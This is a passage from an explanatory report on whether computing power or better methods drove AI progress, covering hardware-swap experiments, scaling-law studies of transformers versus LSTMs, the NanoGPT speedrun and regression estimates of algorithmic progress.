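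MapleSat19, which won an international solver competition in 2019, solved 187 problems on the new machine but only 72 on the old one. Two of the 2003 solvers each solved more than 72 on the new machine. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation for MapleSat19's drop, though they suspected that its developers had tuned it for modern machines with large caches (fast memory next to the processor). People write programs for the computers they have, so a test on old hardware may understate what the same ideas could have done in 1999.

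The experiment also included solvers from three generations of method, which the computer scientist Donald Knuth had programmed in a uniform style without special hardware tricks. His simplest solver uses a method from the early 1960s. It picks a value for a variable, works out the consequences, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. It solved 6 problems on the 1999 machine and still only 6 on the 2019 machine. His most modern solver also works out why each contradiction arose and adds a new condition that prevents the same mistake elsewhere. It solved 30 problems on the old machine and 98 on the new one.

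The first result fits Lighthill's view that the combinatorial explosion would cancel out faster computers, but the second contradicts it. The third answer to the slowness question is nearly right for a bad method, because more speed doesn't help it, but speed helps a good method a great deal on the same problems.

### A digit reader from 1989

Chess programs and SAT solvers mostly follow procedures that people wrote. Modern AI learns from examples, and the closest it has to an experiment pairing programs and machines from different eras involves a small neural network from 1989. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained it to read handwritten digits from zip codes, one of the first practical uses of backpropagation. It had about 9,760 adjustable numbers and learned from 7,291 images, each only 16 pixels square. Training took three days on a workstation.

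In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster than the original training. The original images seem to have disappeared, so he shrank images from a later collection. His copy made 82 errors on 2,007 test images, compared with 102 for the original. The difference probably comes from the images and from details missing from the 1989 paper. The laptop's speed by itself did not improve accuracy, because running the same training faster produces the same network.

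Karpathy then kept the network's size and the training images but added methods that researchers had developed since. A newer measure of error during training made the network fit its training images perfectly but left 87 errors on the test images. A newer procedure for adjusting the numbers cut the errors to 72. Shifting the training images by up to a pixel, to give the network more varied examples, cut them to 43. The last big step was dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step so that it can't rely too much on any one part. Dropout and a simpler formula for the artificial neurons cut the errors to 32.

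Modern methods removed about 60% of the errors, and the finished network would have run as fast as the old one on a 1989 computer, though training would have taken almost twelve days instead of three. For this task the programming claim holds up very well, because the 1989 team's machine could have produced a much better digit reader if they had known the methods. The 60% figure may slightly overstate the gain, since Karpathy judged every change by the same test images, but the drop in errors is too big for that to explain much of it.

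He also tried more data. Training on about 50,000 images cut errors from 82 to 54 with the old methods, and to 24 when he added the new ones. After that he ran out of easy improvements. Several important later inventions help only in much larger networks, and a tiny transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, did worse than the 1989 design at the same size. Karpathy concluded that if he had traveled back to 1989, he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to get further.

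Moravec's complaint about slow research applies here too. A hundred changes tried one after another would take 300 days at three days each, but two and a half hours at 90 seconds each. Karpathy could also skip most of the search, because he already knew which ideas had worked.

### A transformer on a 1970s minicomputer

In 2026 the programmer dbrll went further back and trained a small transformer on a PDP-11/34A, a minicomputer from the 1970s. *ATTN/11* describes the network, which had 1,216 adjustable numbers and learned to reverse a sequence of eight digits, so that 47496365 becomes 56369474. The network reached 100% accuracy after 350 training steps, which took five and a half minutes. The program and network together used 19 of the machine's 32 kilobytes of memory.

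The first version, written in Fortran, would have taken about 6.5 hours. dbrll then set a different learning rate for each part of the network by hand and rewrote everything in assembly language, the machine's own instructions in readable form. The new version used whole numbers instead of decimals and looked up exponentials in a table instead of calculating them. It needed about a quarter as many training steps, and each step took about a sixteenth of the time. Programming alone made training roughly 70 times faster on the same machine, a good example of the unused capacity that the Dartmouth group had complained about.

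1970s hardware could have trained this network, but the design didn't exist until 2017. The task is far too small to show that ideas were always the bottleneck. According to Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology*, reversing a list is trivial for an ordinary program. It is a reasonable exercise for a transformer because the network has to learn where each digit goes. But the rule depends only on position and always covers eight digits, so learning it requires no knowledge of the world.

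A model that writes passable English has to store a lot of information. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, over a million times as many as the PDP-11 model. Even at two bytes each, they would fill the PDP-11's memory about 90,000 times. The blogger dynomight estimates that training GPT-2 took about 10^21 FLOP. At a generous million operations a second, the PDP-11 would have needed 32 million years.

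A seventyfold gain from clever programming is small compared with that, and dbrll's gain depended partly on modern equipment. He tested the arithmetic on a modern computer before writing the assembly code, built a detailed emulator of the old machine, and had help from AI tools.

### What today's training runs would have cost earlier

One can also ask what it would have cost to train a current model on the computers of an earlier time, assuming that people had known how. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* (2026) does the sum for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. ENIAC, which the US Army began using in 1946, did about 500 operations a second. Over its nine-year life, at full speed and without a single breakdown, it could have done about 1.4 × 10^11. Adding up its construction and electricity and converting to 2026 dollars gives about $12 million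 for that amount of work, so 10^26 operations would have cost

10^26 / (1.4 × 10^11) × $12 million ≈ $9 × 10^21

or about 70 million times what the whole world now produces in a year. It would have taken some 700 trillion ENIACs. Each could hold only twenty numbers in its working memory, so the real job would have been even more hopeless.

Titan, the fastest supercomputer in late 2012, could have done the same work for about $12 billion, assuming that the program ran at a quarter of the machine's peak speed. On rented H100 chips today, the same work costs about $105 million. MIT FutureTech says the cost fell 719 trillion-fold from ENIAC to Titan, but its own figures give 719 billion-fold. From Titan to today, the cost fell 114-fold.

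Those ratios cover periods of 66 and 14 years, so comparing them directly makes the improvement since 2012 look smaller than it was. MIT FutureTech takes the contrast to mean that hardware has improved very little since then, but the amount of calculation a dollar buys grew by about 51% a year in the first period and 40% a year in the second, which is not a big change. Some of the recent gain comes from using less precise numbers, since Titan's peak speed is for 64-bit arithmetic and the H100's is for 16-bit.

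MIT FutureTech concludes that for most of AI's history, hardware held it back more than ideas did. As evidence that the ideas came early, it notes that Claude Shannon was predicting English text from the preceding words in 1948 and that Frank Rosenblatt invented a simple artificial neuron in 1957. It admits that some key methods, including backpropagation, were not yet in general use, but argues that researchers with more compute would have found them sooner. That is plausible, but it repeats Moravec's argument, and a cost estimate can't confirm it. The estimate is also only for today's method. If McCarthy was right that a far more efficient method exists, running it on ENIAC could cost far less, though the cost would have to be lower by an enormous factor to have helped anyone in 1955.

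By 2012 the situation was very different. In *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) used a simulation from Epoch AI to estimate the largest training run possible with the GTX 580, a graphics chip for video games. Two of these chips trained AlexNet, the network whose success with photographs in 2012 started the boom in neural networks. The simulation includes the time chips spend waiting for data from each other, which is a serious problem with millions of chips. In three months, 16 million GTX 580s could have completed a run of 10^26 FLOP while working at over 80% of their peak efficiency.

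At $300 each, the 2012 chips would have cost about $5 billion. GPT-4's actual cluster cost about $400 million, so The Decoder's *GPT-4 could have been trained on 2012 GPUs* puts the old chips at roughly ten times the cost. The article gives GPT-4's training as between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. At the lower figure, a tenth as many old chips would have been enough, for about $500 million, not much more than the real cluster.

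Electricity would add to the cost of the chips. A GTX 580 draws about 244 watts, so 16 million would need almost four gigawatts, the output of about four large nuclear reactors. Erdil and Besiroglu also had to guess some of the chip's specifications, such as the delay when one chip sends data to another. But their estimate is within a factor of three of the one for Titan, although the two start from different machines and count different costs. A very rich company or a government could have paid for such a run in 2012.

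Smaller models could also have been trained earlier than they were. dynomight calculates that BlueGene/L, a $290 million supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, could have trained GPT-2 in 41 days in late 2005 if it ran at peak speed throughout. At the 25% of peak speed that MIT FutureTech assumed for Titan, training would have taken about five and a half months. A reader of dynomight's post doubted that anyone could have collected enough suitable text in 2005, since OpenAI used 40 gigabytes from web pages that Reddit users had recommended.

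The obvious reasons nobody tried are that the laboratory worked on nuclear weapons and transformers didn't exist, but dynomight thinks there was a deeper one. If people in 2005 had known only that 10^21 FLOP and a great deal of text would produce a useful language model, they would probably have worked out the rest well before 2018. But they couldn't have known whether it would work, how much it would cost or how good the result would be. People found out by running small experiments as compute got cheaper, and each success attracted more researchers and money. On this account, the machines of 2005 were fast enough to train the model, but compute was still too expensive for people to stumble on the idea.

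Karpathy's memory of the period fits this. In a 2024 remark quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, he recalls that around 2011 progress seemed to depend mainly on better algorithms, and he wasn't sure what he would have done with a computer ten times as big. He changed his mind when OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in 2020, because the model showed that simply training a bigger network made it better at many tasks. But the AlexNet team already expected in 2012 that they could get better results just by waiting for faster chips and bigger datasets, as Erdil and Besiroglu mention.

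### The programming claims of 1955 and 1976

The Dartmouth proposal claimed that researchers were not making full use of their machines and that this was a bigger obstacle than the machines' capacity. The first claim looks right wherever anyone has tested it. Better programs played chess at world-champion level on a 1990s PC, more than doubled the number of logic problems that a 1999 computer could solve, and would have removed most of the errors from a 1989 digit reader. In each case, the hardware could do more than people at the time knew.

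The evidence counts against the second idea. The computers of 1955 were thousands of times slower than a 1990s PC, and Hippke's results suggest that good programs lose their advantage as machines get slower. Every known method for using language would need a machine many factors of a thousand more powerful than any the Dartmouth group had. An experiment with existing programs can't rule out that someone will find a method that could have run on those machines. But researchers have had every reason to look for methods that need less computing power, and after seventy years it seems very unlikely that programming was the larger obstacle in 1955.

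McCarthy's position in 1976 was more careful. Vision, the problem he and Moravec argued about, is a fairly clear test of it. Moravec thought machines were 100,000 to a million times too slow. AlexNet needed two chips, each about 1.6 million times as fast as a 1 MIPS laboratory computer if one instruction counts as one operation. That is surprisingly close to Moravec's upper figure, though partly by luck, since he was estimating the speed needed to see, not to learn.

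Running the finished network takes far less computation than training it. AlexNet does about 1.4 billion operations to label a photograph, so a 1 MIPS computer could have done it in about 25 minutes, or a few hours if the program spent most of its time fetching the network's 60 million numbers from disk. AlexNet therefore passes McCarthy's slow-running test for recognizing objects in photographs. But the same computer would have needed more than 10,000 years to train the network. The shortest path for vision did include a millionfold increase in speed, as McCarthy had conceded it might.

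## Training experiments that separate better methods from more computing power

Swapping programs and machines gives one comparison at a time. To see how method and compute depend on each other, researchers can train networks of many sizes with each method and measure how the better method's advantage changes as compute grows. Language models suit this experiment because their error usually falls smoothly with more compute.

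### Scaling laws and compute-equivalent gain

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how a model's error falls as compute, data or size grows. For compute it usually looks like this:

*L* = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−α)

*L* is the model's error in predicting the next token, and *C* is the training compute in FLOP. *E* is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can always guess the next word of a text. Researchers find *A* and the exponent α by training models of several sizes and fitting a curve. A model that could only narrow the next token down to about 200 equally likely candidates would have an error of 5.3, and one that could narrow it down to about seven would have an error of 1.9.

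Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted this formula to the transformer and the LSTM (long short-term memory), the leading design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. The floor was 1.9 for both, but the exponent was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. This small difference has a larger effect as compute grows. With ten times the compute, the transformer still has 81% of its original error above the floor, and the LSTM has 86%. After a millionfold increase, the figures are 28% and 40%.

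Here is what the published fits give at four levels of compute:

| Training compute (FLOP) | LSTM's error | Transformer's error | Transformer's compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 5.26 | 4.70 | 7 |
| 10^18 | 4.37 | 3.73 | 26 |
| 10^20 | 3.71 | 3.09 | 94 |
| 10^22 | 3.23 | 2.68 | 340 |

In the second row, an LSTM trained with 10^18 FLOP has an error of 4.37. A transformer reaches the same error with about 4 × 10^16 FLOP, a twenty-sixth as much, so its compute-equivalent gain is 26. Setting the two formulas equal shows that the gain grows as *C*^0.28, where 0.28 is 1 − 0.067/0.093, so every hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 3.6.

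The difference between the two errors hardly changes from row to row. The gain grows because the same reduction in error takes more and more compute, especially for the LSTM. This kind of improvement is scale-dependent. If the two exponents were equal, the gain would be the same in every row.

The experiments reached only to somewhere between the first two rows. The rest is extrapolation.

### Replacing the parts of a modern transformer

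Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain a statistical estimate that language-model methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They began with a small transformer of 3.6 million adjustable numbers. They replaced one modern component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach an error of 5.3.

Most components produced only small gains. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from rescaling the numbers in the network before each layer's calculation instead of after it. The modern procedure for adjusting the network during training gave a factor of 1.67, a newer way of marking word order 1.44, and a newer formula for the artificial neurons 1.17. Different schedules for slowing the adjustments changed the result by less than 5%.

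Multiplying such factors overstates the total gain. When the team put four older components back at once, multiplying gave an expected gain of 3.55 times in the modern version's efficiency, but the measured gain was only 1.33. For all the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would do worse there than in the Model T, so the test would overstate the modern engine's importance. The size of the shortfall depends on how the gains are calculated, since using individual training runs instead of fitted curves changes 1.33 to 2.7 and 7.9 to 5.9.

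Some improvements were too hard to test on such small networks, so the team used other researchers' estimates. These were a factor of up to 3 for better training text, about 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into tokens, and 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which split a network into parts and use only a few of them for each token. With these included, eleven years of progress comes to a gain of about 76-fold for a small network, which falls short of 22,000 by a factor of almost 300.

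### Two improvements that grew with compute

To find the rest, the team trained three families of networks at a range of sizes: modern transformers with 1.6 to 29 million adjustable numbers, "retro" transformers with the four older components, and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million adjustable numbers. They tuned each family's learning rate separately.

The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern one's 0.093, so the newer components gave about the same benefit at every size. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, however, grew as the error fell, from 7.9 times the efficiency at an error of 5.3 to 29 times at 4.4. Extending the curves to the amounts of compute that researchers used in 2017, the year the transformer appeared, puts the advantage at about 77 times.

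The other improvement that depended on scale was a better rule for dividing compute between a bigger network and more training text. The rule that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020 favored bigger networks too strongly, partly because they had worked it out on small ones. A DeepMind team corrected it in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla. For a run of 10^22 FLOP, the old rule gives a network of about 41 billion adjustable numbers trained on 40 billion tokens, and the new rule gives about 5 billion numbers and 320 billion tokens. By the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use, the new rule is worth a factor of 3.4 in compute at that scale. The two rules are equally good at around 10^19 FLOP, so someone who had found the new rule while training small networks would have gained almost nothing from it.

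At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the team's figure for a notable model of 2023, the gains are:

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla's correction) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

Because the gains multiply, the team assigns credit in proportion to the logarithm of each gain. By that measure, the two scale-dependent improvements account for 88% of the total, and the transformer alone for 72%. The remaining gap to 22,000 is a factor of 6.5, which might come from better data, smaller inventions that nobody tested, or errors in the exponents.

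Methods seem to keep improving relative to the LSTM as long as people build bigger transformers, even if nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues calculate this effect for a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, whose efficiency grows by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs but doesn't grow at all compared with ordinary transformers.

### What a transformer would have done for a small machine

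These results count against the programming claim as applied to early computers. If the transformer helps mainly at large scale, having it decades earlier would have made little difference. When the two fitted curves are extended to smaller amounts of computation, they cross at roughly 10^13 FLOP, and below that the LSTM is the better design. A laboratory computer of 1 MIPS would have needed about four months to do that much calculation, so a researcher in 1976 who had both designs could have trained them for months and concluded that the transformer was no improvement.

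The crossing point is a very rough estimate, since it lies a thousand times below the smallest runs in the fit. But it agrees with what Karpathy found when he rebuilt the 1989 digit reader, where a tiny transformer did worse than the original design. The transformer also has an advantage that FLOP counts leave out. In training it can process all the tokens of a passage at once, while an LSTM has to take them in order. This makes training much faster on a modern chip with thousands of arithmetic units, but no faster on a computer that does one step after another.

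The same pattern makes a good method hard to recognize on a slow machine. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method could even do worse than its rivals in small tests but better at large scale, so limits on compute make it harder to discover methods as well as to use them. Moravec complained that experiments took too long, but even an experiment that finishes on time can give the wrong answer about which method is better at large scale.

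The methods people use today are the ones that worked best on large machines, and Gundlach's team chose which of them to test by their historical importance. People would have had no reason to keep using a method that got the most out of a tiny computer. So the experiments are good evidence that the best-known method would have been little use in 1976, but they can't show whether some unknown method would have been useful then.

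### How much weight the extrapolation can bear

The figures for 2023 are for training runs more than ten thousand times as large as any in the experiments. Extrapolating that far turns small errors in the exponents into large errors in the result. When the team made the difference between the transformer's and the LSTM's exponents 25% larger or smaller, while keeping the curves fixed to the measured error at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. A cruder check, which also moved the curves away from the measured points, gave a range from 17 to 2.16 million. The transformer and Chinchilla's correction still made up most of the progress in every case, so that finding is much more robust than the estimate of the total.

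The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers spent years finding the best settings for transformers, while very few people have studied how to scale up LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues admit that more tuning might close part of the gap. But their networks processed only 128 tokens of text at a time, about 100 words. Longer passages might have widened the gap, because one of the transformer's main strengths is its ability to use much earlier text.

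These experiments cover only one task, predicting text, and one stage of making a model. They leave out the later training that teaches models to follow instructions or to reason at length before answering, and they include no inventions after 2023.

### The contest to train GPT-2 fastest

A public contest, the modded-nanogpt speedrun, has produced much larger gains on fixed hardware. Contestants train a network about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million adjustable numbers, until its error on a fixed collection of web text falls to 3.28. Everyone uses eight H100 chips, and the fastest time wins. Since the machine and the text stay the same, any improvement must come from the method, so the contest tests the programming claim directly.

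The contest started from a program by Karpathy that took 45 minutes. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, contestants had cut this to 3 minutes by January 2025, then got stuck for half a year before reaching 2 minutes 20 seconds. METR (2026) reviewed all 77 records set by March 2026, when the time stood at 1 minute 26 seconds, 31 times faster than the original program.

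The best-known invention was Muon, a new procedure for adjusting the network's numbers, which the developers of large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted. But most of the speedup came from more routine work. One contestant gained 30% by switching to a newly released tool for programming the part of a transformer that uses information from earlier tokens. An AI agent found that the software was ignoring one of the settings, an error people had missed for months. METR sorted the records, with an AI model's help, by where their ideas came from. Ideas taken directly from existing papers and software multiplied the speed by 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas by 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest by only 1.6.

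So the contestants were at first largely catching up. Karpathy's program followed a recipe close to that of 2019, and they added what other researchers had published since. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), Gundlach, who led the LSTM experiments, therefore spreads the gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, or about 1.6-fold a year. He estimates that nearly all of the gain came from doing fewer operations, and only a factor of 1.1 from using the chips more fully.

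That is still more than Gundlach's own experiments predict. For 2019 to 2023 they imply a gain of 2.85, while the contest's average rate implies 6.77. Gundlach suspects that some of the contest's tricks work only at one size or fit the target too closely, and that his team missed some real improvements. The tricks can't all be so narrow, because the speedups were nearly as large on a version with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers. Unlike the transformer's gains, though, they didn't grow with scale.

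On one GTX 580, the graphics chip used to train AlexNet, the 31-fold gain would cut training time from five months with Karpathy's starting program to about five days with the record program. Eight H100s have about 5,000 times the peak speed of that chip, and the estimate assumes that the older chip would work at the same fraction of its peak and that the network could be made to fit in its small memory. If both assumptions hold, a hobbyist with the record program could have trained a small GPT-2 on a gaming computer in 2012. AlexNet's own training took five or six days on two of these chips. By the same calculation, a 1 MIPS computer would need about 22,000 years instead of 680,000.

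### Cheaper training outside the contest

The contest also keeps the training text fixed, and better text has made a large difference elsewhere. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), says OpenAI spent about $43,000 training the largest GPT-2 in 2019. He says that in January 2026 he trained a model that scored slightly higher on a set of 22 tests for about $73, in three hours on eight H100s. This 600-fold fall in cost combines the effects of changes in hardware, data and method.

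In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes roughly guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better data 8, better learning methods 5, and fitting the software to the chips 2.5. Counting the last two as method, as this report does, would give method a factor of 12.5, about twice that of hardware. Byrnes offers the split only as a check that his general picture is possible, and other splits would fit the total equally well.

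The effects of data are hard to separate from those of method. Karpathy's copies of GPT-2 needed far fewer tokens than the originals seem to have used, but Gundlach thinks much of this reduction came from using text better. OpenAI probably trained on the same text many times, while Karpathy used fresh text throughout. Gundlach estimates that better text alone accounts for a gain of perhaps 2 to 4 times.

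Among larger models, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* compares DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which dates from roughly the same period. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours on somewhat weaker chips, about an eleventh of Llama's 30.8 million. Most of the difference comes from DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion adjustable numbers for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion. But Epoch AI adds that the most valuable of DeepSeek's innovations work best at large scale. A company with a tenth of Meta's computing power could benefit from them, but it is much less clear that one with a millionth could.

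Better methods can reduce the computing power needed even more when a network has to solve only one kind of problem. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a specialized network that learned to solve grid puzzles in about four hours on one chip.

### Byrnes and Forethought on what follows

Byrnes takes Gundlach's results to mean that the transformer was a very important idea and that improvements to the core learning method since 2018 add up to perhaps another factor of 10, or about 30% a year. He sets aside the work of fitting software to chips because its gains are limited, since no program can use more than 100% of a chip and no number can take up less than one bit. Much of this work only keeps pace with the hardware. One of his readers pointed out that, despite years of effort, large training runs went only from about 30% of peak speed in 2019 to about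 40% in 2024, because bigger clusters of chips waste more time communicating.

The same reader objected that Gundlach's team had tested six innovations while the field had produced more than forty, and estimated that Muon alone improved efficiency by a factor of two. A team member replied that many of these came after 2023, outside the period they were trying to explain. Another reader argued that training models to reason should also count as a gain in efficiency, because a small model trained this way can match a much larger one without it. This is a good objection. Byrnes lists such training among the important changes that are hard to express as efficiency, but leaving it out understates how fast methods have improved for solving problems rather than predicting text.

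Byrnes more or less rejects the programming claim for language models. He thinks people working on a given approach soon get close to the best that their hardware and data allow. But he also expects somebody to find a quite different approach that will need very little compute to reach human-level intelligence. Small gains within one approach are not evidence against that prediction, as McCarthy could also have argued, but they don't support it either.

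*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, agrees that most past gains in predicting text depended on growing compute. It argues that Gundlach and colleagues may have understated this. They treated mixture-of-experts as worth a factor of 2 at any size, but one later study estimates a factor of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and another estimates a factor of 20 at 10^20 FLOP. The two estimates differ widely, but both studies found that the gain grows with compute.

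Forethought is more doubtful that the result applies to what models can do. Training by trial and error on problems with checkable answers has probably improved models more than anything else lately, and it seems to need a fairly capable model, since a model that never solves a problem has no successes to learn from. That suggests the gain depends on scale, but nobody has measured how it changes with compute. Some methods work better at small scale, such as filtering out poor training text, which helps small models but may hurt very large ones.

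The essay's most useful point for the old dispute is that with enough compute, people need less insight to recognize a good idea. If the transformer were still unknown in 2026, even a badly written version would beat the LSTM by so much that someone would soon notice. Moravec's point about the flying roof shingle is similar. Forethought draws no firm conclusion about what would happen if compute stopped growing. Progress in methods might slow down, because so much of it has relied on bigger machines. But if each new scale makes different methods worthwhile, the methods found so far are a poor guide to how many remain to be found at today's scale.

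## Statistical studies of what drove AI progress

Training small networks shows how much a method helps, but only if somebody chooses to test that method. Other researchers have tried to divide the credit for AI progress by looking back at the systems people built. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, which trains programs by trial and error, did this without statistics in a two-page essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concluded that general methods that exploit growing compute have always ended up well ahead of methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem.

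He thought researchers kept missing this because computers don't improve much during a typical project. With a fixed amount of compute, the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what people know, and at first this works. Later the gains level off, and the added complexity makes it harder for the program to use faster machines. Then a simpler program based on search or learning overtakes it. In chess, Deep Blue's enormous search beat programs built on human strategy, and the same thing happened in Go about twenty years later. In a speech-recognition contest that the US military's research agency sponsored in the 1970s, statistical programs that did much more calculation beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

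Sutton's rule is close to Moravec's view, and it concerns which methods work best as machines get faster. Somebody still has to invent those methods, so the rule doesn't mean that speed is enough.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied within about a week that people had only moved their ingenuity somewhere else. Machine learning's most celebrated success was image recognition, but it relied on convolutional networks, into which people had built the knowledge that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Brooks thought that making a network learn this too would make training many orders of magnitude more expensive. People also labeled the pictures, designed the network and chose the training recipe. He mentioned a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign, an error that people avoid because they know stop signs are red. He also wanted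 researchers to count the total cost of a solution, including electricity; a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts.

Later work partly supports both Sutton and Brooks. In 2020 Google researchers showed that a transformer with almost no built-in knowledge of images could outperform convolutional networks, as Sutton would expect. But it needed hundreds of millions of training images, and did worse when trained on about a million. The convolutional networks' built-in knowledge greatly reduced the data and computation they needed, as Brooks had argued.

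Sutton and Brooks each chose their own examples. If Sutton is right, most of the improvement across hundreds of systems should accompany increases in compute, whereas Brooks's view implies that better design should account for a large part of it, even where compute grew fastest.

### Estimating how fast methods improved

The simplest approach is to pick a level of performance and measure how much compute each new method needs to reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this at OpenAI in 2020 by retraining well-known image-recognition networks. By 2019 the most efficient one needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had in 2012 to reach the same accuracy, so the compute needed halved about every 15 months.

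This approach ignores everything a newer system can do beyond the chosen level. A regression, which fits one formula to many systems, can use all of the results. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* fitted a formula to about a hundred vision models and found that better methods had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. The uncertainty is large, with a range of 4 to 25 months. Over seven years, doubling every nine months gives a gain of about 650-fold and doubling every 25 months gives only tenfold, so the 44-fold gain falls within the range.

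The best-known estimate for language models comes from 2024. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 models whose developers had reported how well they predicted standard collections of text. The formula is a scaling law with the date added:

*L* = *A* / *N*^α × e^(−*at*) + *B* / *D*^β × e^(−*bt*)

*L* is the error, *N* the number of adjustable parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *t* the time in years. The exponents α and β measure how much the error falls with a bigger network and more text, respectively. The rates *a* and *b* measure how much it falls over time when network size and the amount of text stay the same, which Ho and colleagues attribute to better methods.

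Dividing *b* by β converts the benefit of a later date into an equivalent amount of text. If β is 0.04, about what Ho and colleagues found, doubling the text cuts the second part of the error by 2.7%. If that part also falls by 3.5% a year when model size and the amount of text are held fixed, a year of better methods is equivalent to about 1.3 doublings of text. The same calculation works for model size, and combining the two results gives the equivalent in compute.

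By this method, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 90% range of roughly 2 to 22 months. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives the 22,000-fold gain that Gundlach's team later tried to explain with experiments. But Ho and colleagues point out that their data contain no gain of even 10,000-fold, because early researchers had no reason to train old designs with huge amounts of compute. If the halving time were 22 months, the gain over the same nine years would be about 30-fold.

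Meanwhile, the compute that developers used grew about a millionfold, or 20 doublings, compared with 14 from better methods, so compute accounts for about 58% of the total. Ho and colleagues also divided the credit using Shapley values, which average each change's effect over the different orders in which people could have made the changes. For example, if a faster machine would add 10 points to an old program's score and 50 to a new one's, the machine's Shapley value is 30 points. By this measure, compute accounted for between 60% and 95% of the improvement in performance. Better methods accounted for 24% of the improvement between a 2012 network and GPT-3, but only 7% between an early 2018 transformer and GPT-3.

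### Doubts about the eight-month figure

Methods improved and compute grew nearly every year, so their effects are hard to separate. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of their formula. Some let the exponents change over time, as they would if newer methods benefited more from compute, and these predicted the data almost as well as the preferred version. Data on published models therefore can't show whether methods improved steadily or mainly helped larger models.

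This uncertainty is large for the transformer. Ho and colleagues estimate that it cut the compute needed by a factor of about 8 at 10^22 FLOP, while extrapolating the experiments of Gundlach's team to the same scale gives a factor of 340. A likely reason for the gap is that the formula uses the same exponents for every type of network. If the transformer's advantage grew as people built bigger models, most of that growth would appear in the formula as progress over time.

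In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) pointed out that developers decide how much compute and text to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. This can bias estimates of how much better methods contribute to progress. If the companies with the best methods also use the most text, the regression attributes some of the methods' effect to the text, because it has no measure of how good each company's methods are. The estimate for methods is then too low. If companies with good methods use less text because they are already ahead, the estimate is too high.

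Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dates and amounts of text from the study. When methods improved by 45% a year in the simulations, the regression estimated 16.5% in one case and 93% in the other. The exact size of the bias depends on his assumptions, but it can clearly be large.

He also found a hint that the published estimate of progress is too high. In experiments that keep the method fixed, β is about 0.37, nine times the value in the regression. Because the rate of progress is *b* divided by β, a β nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. If β is 0.37, the compute needed would halve every six years instead of every eight months, and the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to threefold.

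Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate, and it is almost certainly too severe. Ho and colleagues omitted from their main formula the floor that scaling laws usually include. This makes both β and *b* smaller, so their ratio may not change much. A threefold gain in nine years is hard to reconcile with the 31-fold gain in the GPT-2 speedrun, which reflects about seven years of progress.

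### What 809 language models show

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used scores on a test instead of the error in predicting text. Their data cover 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The test, MMLU-Pro, consists of difficult multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and they corrected the scores for guessing. Their formula is

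ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(*C*) + period + developer + remainder

Here *y* is the score as a fraction and *C* is the training compute. The left side, called the log-odds, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where further changes are harder. Scores of 50%, 73% and 88% have log-odds of 0, 1 and 2. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which raises a score of 50% to 69%.

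The period term measures methods that spread to everyone. Models from the last of three periods, which began in July 2024, did 0.69 better than models from the first period with the same compute and the same developer. Getting 0.69 from compute alone would take

10^(0.69 / 0.79) ≈ 7.5

times as much, so the shared gain in efficiency was 7.5-fold. However, models from the middle period already did 0.70 better, which means that the estimate contains no shared gain after about the middle of 2024. Among the ten major developers alone, the gain was only about 2.2-fold, and the data are too noisy to rule out no gain at all.

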